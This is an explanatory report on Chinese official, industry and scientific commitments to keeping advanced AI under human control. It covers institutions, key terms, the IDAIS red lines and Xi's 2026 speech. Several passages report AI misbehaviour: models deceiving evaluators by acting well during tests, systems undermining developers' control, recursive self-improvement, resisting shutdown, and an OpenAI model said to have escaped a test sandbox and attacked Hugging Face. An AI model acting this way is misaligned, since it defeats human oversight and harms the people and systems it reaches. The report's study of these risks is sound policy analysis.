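# Chinese government and industry commitments on keeping advanced AI under human control

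## Who makes AI safety commitments in China, and what do they mean by control?

China's leaders, standards bodies, scientists and companies have issued statements, guidelines, rules and pledges committing to keep people able to direct, correct and stop advanced AI systems. In an early official example from 2021, a committee advising the Ministry of Science and Technology published ethical norms that called for AI to be "always under human control", according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). In December 2024 an industry alliance released its AI Safety Commitments, signed by 17 companies, and in July 2026 Xi Jinping, China's leader, spoke publicly about the danger of losing control of AI.

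Chinese AI safety commitments are hard for newcomers to interpret because the organizations making them have similar names and overlapping staff, and the Chinese words for safety and control each have several meanings. A commitment to "safe and controllable" AI can concern systems that ignore their operators, chatbots that give politically sensitive answers, or a supply of chips that the US government might cut off.

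### The institutions

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet censor, also regulates AI and has the most direct power over what companies release. A company needs its review before offering a generative AI product to the public. In *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, Elmgren and Guest (2024) survey the Chinese institutions that do work like that of the British and American AI safety institutes. They judge that if China ever blocked a model on safety grounds, the CAC would probably make the decision.

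The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) is more concerned with developing the industry. Its research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), publishes articles that explain the ministry's thinking, contributes to policy and legislation, and has tested AI systems as a third party since 2018. By March 2024 it had evaluated more than 60 models from more than 30 organisations, including Huawei and Baidu. But several experts told Elmgren and Guest that companies take part largely for commercial reasons, since a good score helps to sell a product.

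CAICT also runs the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China (AIIA), which dates from 2017 and issued the AI Safety Commitments. Formally, the AIIA is an association of companies, universities and other organisations, with no regulatory power. Its independence from the state is less clear. Singer and colleagues describe it as "guided by MIIT". In *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an October 2025 article in AI Frontiers, the same three researchers call it "a part of CAICT".

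The alliance's plenary meeting of February 2026 shows the overlap. According to SESEC's *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026), an account by a European standards project in China, a deputy director-general from MIIT told the alliance in a keynote speech what the ministry wanted from it, and CAICT's president then set out the alliance's priorities for the year. Both asked for stronger industry self-discipline, the Chinese term for voluntary rules that companies adopt through an association. A former vice minister of MIIT chairs the alliance's strategic committee. Companies that make commitments to the AIIA are therefore making them to people who work for, or used to work for, the ministry that oversees their industry.

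The alliance's size is a poor measure of its importance in advanced AI, because only a few of its members build the kind of model that might one day be hard to control. By early 2026 it had 1,439 member organisations and 45 working groups, including new groups for agriculture and smart ports. According to a 2021 count, it then had more than 500 members, most of them large companies that did not specialise in AI.

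Like MIIT, the CAC works through an association. It manages the China Cyberspace Security Association, where the government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory leads a working group on safety evaluation. Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Ant Group belong to it.

TC260, the national technical committee on cybersecurity within China's official standards body, develops technical standards. Its AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024 is a voluntary guide to AI risks. Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) reports that more than 350 people from over 200 organisations attended a meeting of the committee's AI group in Shanghai in May 2026 and discussed 16 proposed national standards.

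### China's counterpart to an AI safety institute

In late 2023, Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models for dangerous abilities. China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), debuted in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. According to its website, its purpose was to represent China in dialogue with such institutes abroad.

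*What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), from DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, lists eight members of the CnAISDA coalition: Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and two research bodies under MIIT, CAICT and CCID. CnAISDA uses Tsinghua's postal address and telephone number, and several of its leading figures come from the university. Forming a coalition spared the government from choosing among institutions that had each hoped to become the national institute.

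The state's role in CnAISDA remains unclear. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister and the association's main public voice, wrote that it was "established with government support", and an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, publicly confirmed this backing. Neither statement identifies which ministry CnAISDA answers to, if any.

In October 2025 AI Frontiers reported that CnAISDA had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese. The British institute, by comparison, began with about £50 million a year and went on to employ more than 100 people. There is little sign that CnAISDA has changed since. Paul Triolo, who attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, still described it as a network of organisations in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) and did not mention staff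 or money.

Triolo does not regard this as a failure. He argues that foreigners looking for China's safety institute were asking the wrong question, because Beijing prefers to spread such work over several specialised bodies, as it does in semiconductors and biotechnology. He has a point, since the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT do test models, whatever CnAISDA itself lacks. But Triolo also finds little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory, which he rates as perhaps the most technically capable evaluator, can legally demand access to a company's model before release. A British-style institute has often depended on voluntary access too, so part of the gap is that the Shanghai laboratory is less independent, because it builds frontier models itself and would be testing its competitors' models.

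The association's founding document shows how a Chinese commitment can differ between its English and Chinese texts. The English text calls on scientists and governments to "set early warning thresholds", meaning stated levels of danger at which someone has to act, for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese text, which Singer and colleagues reprint beside the English, calls only for early warning (预警) about such systems and contains no word for a threshold. The association's name also differs. In Chinese it is a "network" for "development and safety", in that order, while the usual English version puts safety first.

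### Safety, control and loss of control

The word 安全 (*ānquán*) means both safety and security. It appears in the Chinese terms for national security and cybersecurity, and Chinese speakers also use it for AI safety in the international sense. For example, the safety and values category on FlagEval, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's testing platform, included checks on whether a model would help with a cyberattack and whether it would produce content "harmful to the national image". As of late 2024, the category had no test of whether a model could cause harm autonomously. A developer could therefore report a good safety score without anyone having tested whether the model would stay under human control.

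Opinions differ on how much the everyday meaning of "safety" has changed since then. Alvin Wang Graylin, writing alongside Triolo, says that his contacts close to the regulators still define it as security and information control. Triolo left the same conference convinced that the term was starting to include loss of control and the misuse of AI for weapons. They may both be right, since Graylin was describing regulators and companies, and Triolo was mostly describing researchers.

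可控 (*kěkòng*), "controllable", is harder to define. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute, writes in DigiChina's *Forum* on the July 2026 conference that it has been a constant theme of Chinese AI policy and can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The former vice minister Wang Jiangping used it in the last sense at the AIIA's plenary. When he called for an "autonomous and controllable full-stack technology architecture", he meant chips, software and models that China can supply for itself, not models that obey their operators.

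Xi used the same adjective in July 2026, when he promised better laws, standards and ethical guidelines to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI policy whom Elmgren and Guest cite, has argued that the Communist Party historically used this phrase to refer mainly to national security and state control over the technology, and much less to the technical safety of the systems.

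A Chinese promise of controllable AI can refer to the state's control of an industry, the country's control of its supply chain, or human control of AI systems. Context sometimes shows which is meant. In a 2023 paper on governing large models, CAICT's researchers clearly meant human control. They listed humans losing control of AI among the risks and cited warnings that badly controlled models could surpass human intelligence and become the dominant force on Earth.

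失控 (*shīkòng*), "loss of control", is narrower. Arcesati takes it to refer to AI systems going wrong in ways that escape human direction, and she considers Xi's speech his first known use of it for AI. She is cautious about what this implies. An essay in the party's main theoretical journal, published a day before the speech, seemed to stretch human control to include preserving human judgement and power in a society full of AI. That worry is reasonable, but it is different from loss of control, because a society could lose its habits of judgement even if its machines were perfectly obedient. The word doesn't imply alarm either. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), from the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, found that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable.

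### What Chinese laboratories mean by AGI

Most discussions of losing control of AI are about artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, translates most literally as "general-purpose AI", and Elmgren and Guest point out that it can mean either. General-purpose AI already exists in models that write, translate and program, while AGI usually implies something considerably more advanced. A mistranslation can therefore make a modest rule for today's chatbots read as a statement about machines that rival people, or the reverse.

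Graylin reports that Chinese laboratories define AGI practically, as AI "smart enough to do human work", and treat it as one long-term goal among several. He says they do not picture a conscious or godlike machine. His evidence is a week of conversations at a conference, so it cannot show what every laboratory believes. If he is right, a Chinese company can announce that it is pursuing AGI without believing that it is building something likely to escape its control. The practical definition does not reduce the danger, because a system able to do most human work could presumably also do the work of the engineers who supervise it.

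### Four kinds of commitment

The force of a commitment depends on whom it binds and what happens to someone who breaks it, so two commitments with nearly identical wording can differ greatly.

| Kind | Example | Whom it binds | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's statement | Xi's promise of controllable AI, July 2026 | Nobody in law, though officials take direction from it | No legal penalty |
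| Technical framework | TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework | Nobody; developers may choose to follow it | Nothing, unless a regulator or a binding standard takes up its content |
| Law or regulation | The rules on generative AI for the public | Every provider within their scope | Official action; the CAC can keep a product off the market |
| Company pledge | The AIIA's AI Safety Commitments | The companies that signed | No legal penalty; possible damage to a company's standing |

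A leader's words deserve more weight than the table suggests. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, who was in Shanghai for the conference, describes the speeches there as guidance that companies will interpret and may gain from following. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects Xi's speech to lead to more testing of models before release and stricter rules on what companies can publish. Still, it can take a long time for a statement to lead to an institution. In July 2024 the party's Third Plenum, a leadership meeting that set economic and social policy for the next five years, resolved to create a system for supervising AI safety. Many observers expected this to lead to a domestic testing institute. Fifteen months later, AI Frontiers judged that the body China had built, CnAISDA, was closer to a platform for talking to foreigners.

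Regulations and pledges are easy to confuse because they often cover the same products and appear at the same time. *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a news bulletin from the national engineering centre for industrial cybersecurity (工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心), reported one of each in a single week of July 2026. Interim measures on AI services that imitate human interaction came into force, and a self-discipline convention on how AI agents handle personal data was published. In the Chinese titles, 暂行办法 ("interim measures") indicates a regulation enforced by a government agency, while 自律公约 ("self-discipline convention") indicates a promise among companies, and a company that breaks it answers first to the other signatories.

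## Why do some Chinese scientists think advanced AI could escape control?

The best-known Chinese warnings about loss of control come from scientists and policy scholars at state-backed universities and institutes. Zeng Yi argues that nobody has given a superintelligence (a system far more capable than any person) a reason to protect people. Andrew Yao expects sufficiently intelligent models to deceive people. Zheng Nanning worries about AI that improves itself faster than people can follow, and Xue Lan thinks international AI governance is too fragmented to work well. Many Chinese developers and regulators put other problems first, such as criminal misuse, banned content and a shortage of advanced chips.

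### Four arguments

Zeng directs a research centre on AI ethics and governance at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In July 2023 he told the United Nations Security Council that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. He explained the long-term risk by saying that "we haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind", and he thought that doing so might take decades. In March 2024 he told an interviewer that a superintelligence would see humans as humans see ants. On a panel with the US senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026, he said there was no scientific evidence that a superintelligence could be kept safe enough to avoid catastrophe, and no practical method for doing so. MIRI, an American advocacy institute, includes these remarks in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo collecting evidence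 that China would cooperate on AI risk. The remarks don't establish how many of Zeng's colleagues agree with him.

He starts from the premise that machines will one day far exceed human intelligence. Intelligence alone does not make a system care about less intelligent beings, so developers would have to build in that concern or find another way to restrain the system. Nobody has shown how to do either, so building a superintelligence now would be a gamble. Such a system could harm people without being hostile to them, much as people destroy anthills when they pave a road.

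Developers already train models on human writing and reward them for being helpful, and a critic could argue that this might produce something like concern for people. But Zeng's 2026 remark was about systems far more capable than today's, and good behaviour in current models is weak evidence of how those systems would behave. A sceptic can fairly object that he is asking for proof no developer could supply, since nobody can collect direct evidence about a superintelligence before one exists.

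Yao won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, and is a dean at Tsinghua University. In June 2025, according to MIRI, he warned: "Once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people". Yicai Global's *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* reports that a month later he cited several experts' view that people would struggle to control AI smarter than themselves. In the same remarks, he also said that people around the world could live better lives if safety governance was done well.

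Deception matters because developers learn what a model will do mainly by testing it. If a model can recognise a test and behave well until it is over, a good result is weak evidence of how it will behave after release, and more testing of the same sort would not help much. Yao's prediction goes further than the evidence, since models that deceive in some tests today may not deceive more as they become more intelligent. Developers might also learn to detect deception.

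Zheng, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, argued on one slide of a keynote speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 that AI could escape human control by improving itself. He said that AI already shows some capacity to do this, and that once it is in charge of its own training, it will develop faster and could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". This process is called recursive self-improvement, because each improved system helps make the next one. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing AI safety organisation, summarises his argument.

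AI progress could speed up without becoming uncontrollable, since each gain might be harder to find than the last, or experiments might have to wait for chips. Zheng also warned on the slide that companies and countries that rush to deploy AI may win a temporary strategic advantage, but will probably weaken human oversight and their ability to explain what their systems do. People could lose control that way even without runaway growth in capability.

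Xue, who heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, focuses on institutions. He said on the April 2026 panel that the many regional and bilateral agreements on AI were "fragmented and not as effective as they should be". His point makes the other three arguments harder to answer, because even if one laboratory found a reliable way to control a superintelligence, nothing would oblige its competitors abroad to use it. Zeng, Wang and colleagues similarly write in a report for the World Internet Conference, a China-based organisation, that individual countries struggle to impose effective constraints on AI, while no country can escape its effects.

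Yao and Xue also co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* with Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024). The paper lists "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems" among the risks of more capable AI.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Several of these scientists have worked out their demands with foreign colleagues at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of private meetings that each end in a public statement. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, a Tsinghua professor and former president of Baidu, started the series in October 2023 with Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. The non-profit Safe AI Forum runs it. Participants sign the statements as individuals and cannot commit a government or a company.

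The first meeting, near Oxford, asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, an announcement from Russell's research centre. The second, in Beijing in March 2024, produced the most specific list of dangers. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) named five things that no AI system should do or be able to do:

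- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance, which includes creating new systems of similar or greater ability;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons;
- carry out cyberattacks autonomously that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
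- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it is likely, or able, to cross the other four lines.

Zheng's worry corresponds to the first line and Yao's to the last. The wording leaves room for argument. For example, a system that writes its successor's training code at an engineer's request has human approval, but the statement does not specify how much a person must understand before the approval counts.

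The later statements kept the idea of red lines but changed what they asked for and which danger came first.

| | Beijing, March 2024 | Venice, September 2024 | Shanghai, July 2025 | London, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Misuse and loss of control as AI approaches human intelligence | The same, with no adequate science of control | AI that deceives its developers and escapes control | People using AI for cyberattacks and biological attacks |
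| Red lines | The five above | Builds on the Beijing lines and adds early-warning thresholds | Global, verifiable lines on what AI must never do | No new list; thresholds for cyber capability |
| Asked of governments | Register the largest models and training runs; tie market access to global standards | Prepare for emergencies; require independent audits; create an international body | Mandate safety checks; support an international body on standards and verification | Protect infrastructure; build testing capacity; put cyber thresholds into a legal compact |
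| Asked of developers | Show that systems will not cross the lines; spend a third of research budgets on safety | Make a safety case before deploying the most capable models | Test models rigorously; monitor them before and after release | Delay risky releases; check users' identities; filter dangerous biological data from training |
| Chinese signatories include | Yao, Zhang, Xue, Zeng, Fu Ying; Zhang Peng (Zhipu AI); Li Hang (ByteDance) | Yao, Xue, Zeng, Fu; Tang Jie (Zhipu AI) | Yao, Zhang, Xue, Fu; Zhu Yibo (StepFun); Wei Kai and Hu Naying (CAICT) | Yao, Zhang |

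The Venice meeting gave the most detailed account of what would count as proof of safety. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) notes that testing gives only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model and cannot guarantee that it is safe. It therefore calls on developers of the most capable models to submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Engineers in other dangerous industries already do this. Models above an early-warning threshold, set below a red line, would need a safety case, and states could require independent experts to approve it before any further training.

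The safety case partly answers the complaint that Zeng demands impossible proof, because it requires only a reasoned argument that the design is safe, which a developer can make before deploying the system or training it further. It is unclear whether anyone could write a convincing one for a superintelligence, since the necessary science, according to the statement, has not been developed.

At the Shanghai meeting in July 2025, the signatories wrote that some existing systems already showed both the ability and the tendency to undermine their developers' efforts at control. Earlier statements had described deception as a future problem. Concordia AI, whose chief executive signed the Shanghai statement, sees its tone as more urgent than that of the earlier ones.

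The Shanghai list of signatories is also the most relevant to China's company pledges. IDAIS lists Wei Kai, who directs CAICT's AI institute and chairs the general working group of the AIIA, and Hu Naying, who chairs a governance group in the alliance's safety committee. The AIIA issued the AI Safety Commitments, so two of its senior people have endorsed the view that AI systems already undermine human control. Most large developers are missing from the lists of signatories. ByteDance's head of research signed in Beijing, and Zhipu AI was represented there and in Venice, but nobody signed any of the first four statements as an employee of Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu or DeepSeek.

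In April 2026 the London meeting turned to misuse. Its statement, which Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints in Chinese and English, predicts that within a year people with very few resources will have some cyberattack capabilities that only states used to have. The statement then covers biological misuse, and near the end it lists loss of control as one of the "broader set of risks ahead". Yao and Zhang both signed it, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

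The London text also says that some frontier systems can carry out offensive cyber operations that once took specialists weeks, and that they give substantially more help with virology protocols than internet access alone. If that is right, AI had come close to two of the five Beijing red lines, and may have crossed them, within about two years. The governments concerned had not set up the international regime meant to prevent this. The London signatories concluded that voluntary commitments alone would not be enough for dangerous cyber capabilities, and asked for legally agreed thresholds that would trigger testing and delayed release. They thought delay was especially important for open-weight models, which many Chinese companies release and nobody can recall after publication.

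### Chinese researchers and developers with other priorities

The people who build models in China generally sound less worried. In July 2026 Graylin found that loss of control was largely absent from Chinese laboratories' priorities, although some safety institutions were paying it more attention. Most laboratories treated safety as compliance with government rules, which they already found burdensome. Graylin doesn't name the people he spoke to. The low priority also doesn't prove that developers think the risk is remote, since they might neglect it because the regulator doesn't ask about it.

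Other Chinese experts have publicly raised different concerns. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned in July 2025 that people could misuse advanced AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cui Yong, a network specialist at Tsinghua, is concerned about AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. According to Digital Watch's *China science groups release global AI governance initiative*, he asks who is responsible for their decisions and how to stop criminals from using them for telecom fraud. His colleague Liang Zheng stresses that governance is lagging behind the technology and that the gap in capabilities between countries is widening. These statements don't deny that AI could escape control, but the concerns they raise would lead a government to spend its money and attention differently.

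One argument for this ordering is that everyday harms are already happening. Even the report that Zeng co-led for the World Internet Conference opens with them. Zeng and colleagues count about 400 AI incidents worldwide in 2019 and more than 7,900 in 2024. Over 60% of the incidents involve robustness and digital security, privacy and human rights, or transparency and accountability. A regulator with limited staff has good reason to start with these problems. However, the count is a poor guide to extreme risks, because a permanent loss of control would happen only once and its absence from past records is weak evidence of how likely it is.

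The case for putting misuse first is stronger. A terrorist who uses AI to attack a power grid already has a motive, so the argument doesn't depend on a theory about what goals a machine might develop. The London statement, which Yao signed, follows much the same order for near-term work. Some remedies, such as testing for dangerous capabilities and delaying release, would help whether the attacker was a person or an AI system. But identity checks on users do nothing about a model that deceives its developers, so a country could deal well with misuse and remain unprepared for loss of control.

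Sceptics can also object that the scientists are attributing human ambitions to a machine. Chinese laboratories mostly describe AGI as a tool for doing human work, and a tool has no desire to escape. This objection applies to Zeng's ant analogy but not to Zheng's argument, because a training process can advance faster than people can supervise it without having any ambitions. Nor does it apply to the Beijing red lines, which describe how systems behave. In July 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of a sealed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident showed that software can exceed its permitted limits whether or not it has ambitions. It doesn't prove the scientists right about permanent loss of control, because the defenders could still respond. Kristy Loke, who contributed to the same collection as Graylin, notes that they used GLM-5.2, a Chinese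 open-weight model, after an American one had refused to help.

Falling behind the United States is another concern. Several developers told Graylin that if Washington really cared about safety, it would let China have more computing power, because laboratories short of it are more likely to skimp on testing. The argument is convenient for companies that want chips, and in making it the developers partly concede Zheng's point that competition weakens oversight. More chips could pay for better testing, but they could also speed up the self-improvement Zheng fears. A stronger argument would be that a company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors, which is the kind of coordination problem Xue writes about.

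Scientists who worry about catastrophe have tried to reassure people who fear falling behind. *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI* (2023), an essay that appears to come from Zeng's research centre, argues that controlling AI's safety risks is meant to keep its development steady and healthy, not to hinder it. This argument is easier to accept for a test that takes a week than for an order not to train a model until experts approve it, as the Venice statement envisages.

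On balance, the sceptics have a good case about what to do first, but a weaker one for postponing work on loss of control. Zeng thinks it may take decades to give a superintelligence reasons to protect people, so even someone who expects superintelligence to be decades away has a reason to support the research now.

### The initiative of 16 scientific associations

In April 2026, much more mainstream bodies raised the concern in a joint initiative on global AI governance. The sixteen Chinese scientific and technological associations that issued it include the China Computer Federation and the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence. *New initiative advocates for global AI governance*, Jiang's (2026) report for the state-run China Daily, says the initiative names "loss of control, self-replication and autonomous escape" as potential systemic risks. The initiative also calls for safety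 to be a bottom-line requirement of AI research, so that the technology stays under human control.

Self-replication was the first of the Beijing red lines, so at least some of the dialogues' vocabulary is now common among Chinese scientific bodies. But the associations devote much of their text to other matters. They list algorithm abuse, false information, privacy leaks and model manipulation as risks, say every country has an equal right to take part in AI research and governance, and oppose "technological hegemony", a phrase Chinese officials often use to criticize the United States. They call for a governance body under the United Nations, more training for developing countries and closer academic exchange.

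As Jiang describes it, the initiative requires no tests and sets no threshold at which a developer must stop, so it is much less demanding than the Beijing or Venice statements. It matters because China's main computing society signed it, which makes it harder to dismiss a warning about AI escaping control as the view of a few internationally minded professors.

### How the scientists reach policymakers

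Some of these people have direct access to China's leaders. In April 2025 Zheng briefed the Politburo, the group of 24 senior officials at the top of the Communist Party. He presented his slide on self-improving AI three months later, and Concordia AI found no earlier public comment from him on the safety or governance of advanced AI. His later speech doesn't show whether he gave the Politburo the same warning, since he may have developed the argument after the briefing.

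Xue and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, have more regular connections. A Carnegie Endowment profile of CnAISDA (2025) describes Xue as an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. It counts him, Yao and Fu among the "policy entrepreneurs" to whom the association gives a formal platform. Such positions let them present ideas to officials, but it is much harder to trace whether officials act on those ideas.

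On the second day of the Beijing dialogue, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials and to chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the AI company 01.AI, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", but this account comes from the event's organisers, and enthusiasm in a private meeting is not a commitment. After the Shanghai dialogue, the participants also presented their statement to officials and company executives.

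Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate known for warning about AI, also met senior officials in Shanghai in July 2025. He, Yao and others met Chen Jining, the city's party secretary and a Politburo member, and Hinton separately met Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology. He told the ministry that AI must remain under human control. The official summaries do not list the dangers they discussed, but Concordia AI infers from Hinton's public speeches that he probably raised loss of control.

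Similar ideas have since appeared in official documents. According to MIRI, the third version of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework warned in September 2026 that recursive self-improvement might exceed human anticipation and control. The wording is close to that on Zheng's slide. Zheng may have influenced the framework, but its drafters could equally have taken the idea from foreign research or from the incidents the framework describes, in which models reportedly resisted shutdown and broke out of containment.

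## What have China's leaders committed to?

China's leaders have said since at least 2023 that AI must stay under human control. In July 2026, Xi Jinping told an international audience in Shanghai that safeguards against losing control of AI must keep improving. These commitments are mostly statements of principle. The promises specific enough to check have mainly covered other things, such as training courses for developing countries and a new international organisation. In their main statements on human control of AI, the leaders have not named any capability that Chinese developers must never build, or any test result that would require them to stop.

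### From the Security Council to Davos

China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, spoke at the July 2023 UN Security Council meeting where Zeng Yi warned about human extinction. He said that regulation had to stop AI "from turning into a runaway wild horse" (Zhang, 2023, *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*). He called for testing throughout the life of an AI system, so that people could always "press the stop button at critical moments". He also wanted leading technology companies to make clear who is responsible for their systems, and to avoid developing or using technologies that might have serious negative consequences.

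Taken literally, Zhang's request to companies goes further than most of what Chinese leaders have said since, because it covers development as well as use and so would require companies to leave some systems unbuilt. But Zhang didn't specify which technologies he meant or who would decide. He also accused "a certain developed country" of forming exclusive clubs and obstructing other countries' technological progress. Chinese officials have made similar complaints alongside most of their later statements about controlling AI.

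In October 2023, China published the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi describes as his own proposal. China later reprinted it with three newer documents in a submission to a UN commission on science and technology (China, 2025). The initiative makes developers responsible for ensuring that AI "always remains under human control". It also proposes a system for testing AI according to its level of risk, and supports talks at the UN about an international institution to govern AI.

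A few weeks later China signed the Bletchley Declaration, a very general statement that about thirty governments, including the United States, adopted at a British summit on AI safety. According to MIRI, the signatories agreed that AI should be "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible" and that international cooperation was the best way to address many of its risks.

The three later documents in China's submission say less about human control. The Shanghai Declaration, issued at the World AI Conference in July 2024, encourages "more timely and agile self-discipline norms for the industry", and the AIIA released its AI Safety Commitments five months later. In a September 2024 capacity-building plan, China promised ten more training programmes by the end of 2025, mainly for developing countries. The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 asks governments to share information about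 threats and prepare for emergencies. All four documents in the submission say AI should be controllable (可控), but none contains the word 失控 ("loss of control").

Two senior leaders also spoke about AI governance in 2025, and MIRI quotes both. At Davos in January, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned that "reckless competition among countries" would produce a "gray rhino", meaning an obvious danger that people ignore. He offered to discuss "robust rules" under the UN. In July, Premier Li Qiang told the Shanghai conference that countries should agree on a global framework for governing AI "as soon as possible". Ding's warning resembles Zheng Nanning's argument that rushing to deploy AI weakens oversight, but Ding proposed negotiation as the remedy.

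China also wants a say in who writes the rules. In December 2024 its ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that a small number of countries should not determine how the world governs AI, according to China Daily's *China's ambassador urges equitable access to bridge North-South divide* (2024). A framework that Washington and its allies drafted before opening it to China would therefore not meet Li's request, however strict its safety rules.

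### Human control of nuclear weapons

Xi made his narrowest and clearest commitment with Joe Biden in Lima in November 2024. They agreed that people, not AI, must decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never said this before, according to a White House transcript. China's official summary of the meeting included the same point, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported.

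Most Chinese statements about controlling AI are addressed to developers or to the world at large. In Lima, Xi accepted a limit on the Chinese state's own use of AI, but it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. An AI system could still interpret the radar data or rank the options, and a leader with a few minutes to decide might do little more than approve its recommendation. The published wording also includes no way for China or the United States to check what the other does.

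This gap may matter more as armed forces adopt AI. In June 2026 Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, told a UN meeting that military use of AI had become an irreversible trend, according to Fudan University (2026).

### Instructions to Chinese officials

The party uses its own documents to direct officials, so in one respect they are stronger commitments than speeches abroad. The Third Plenum of July 2024, which resolved to create a system for supervising AI safety, also promised to "improve the mechanisms for developing and managing generative artificial intelligence". This second promise is in the culture chapter of the plenum's decision, under a heading about governing the internet. The same item covers online public opinion and the protection of minors, so managing AI here plainly includes managing the content it produces.

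Xi raised loss of control with the Politburo on 30 January 2026, at a study session on "future industries". These include quantum technology, nuclear fusion, brain-computer interfaces and embodied AI, meaning AI in robots and other physical machines. The invited expert was Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT. The official summary, translated in CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026), mentioned only a need to "guard against related risks".

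The party journal *Qiushi* published the speech itself on 1 June, according to Li (2026), in *Accelerating Forward-Looking Layout and Development of Future Industries*. In the full Chinese text, Xi tells officials to build systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. He wants them to prepare for new kinds of risk, including technology getting out of control (技术失控), ethical failures and misuse of data.

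The January warning applied to the whole list of industries and was part of one sentence in a speech mostly about winning a technological lead. This makes it weak evidence that Xi was thinking of an AI system that resists its operators. But it does show that he included loss of control in his instructions to senior officials more than five months before he mentioned it to foreigners.

### Xi's speech in Shanghai

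On 17 July 2026, Xi spoke in person at the World AI Conference for the first time. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati points out that his fullest earlier remarks on AI came at Politburo study sessions, which outsiders knew only from summaries. In this public speech, he made what she considers his first known reference to loss of control of AI specifically.

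In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) began by asking how people should "get along with thinking machines". He made four points about innovation, security, respect for different civilisations and global governance. On security, he said that AI should be "a trusted tool for humanity" and that governments should take its "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险) seriously.

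He did not define either kind of risk. 内生 literally means growing from within, so an inherent risk presumably comes from the AI system itself, such as a flaw in its training that makes it behave unpredictably. A model that deceives its developers would be an inherent risk on this reading. 衍生 means derived, which suggests harm from how people use AI, such as fraud or lost jobs.

Arcesati sees the distinction as a sign that Xi may be worried about safety flaws in the design of models. She does not think it shows that China's leaders share the international safety community's concern about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group focuses more on the phrase's prominent place in the speech. She writes that Chinese leaders used to leave AI safety until the end or list it with other topics. Xi had also discussed AI safety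 at some length at a national science conference a few days earlier.

Xi called for four measures: laws and regulations, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. They could work in sequence. Laws would set requirements for developers, monitoring would detect a system that misbehaved, and a warning would reach the people responsible, who would shut the system down or limit the damage. Three of the four only help once a dangerous system exists. A law could forbid companies to build one, but Xi didn't say what the laws should forbid.

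The official English text is also a little firmer than the Chinese text that Xi delivered. In the English version, governments "should put in place" these systems, while in the Chinese they should promote building them (推动构建).

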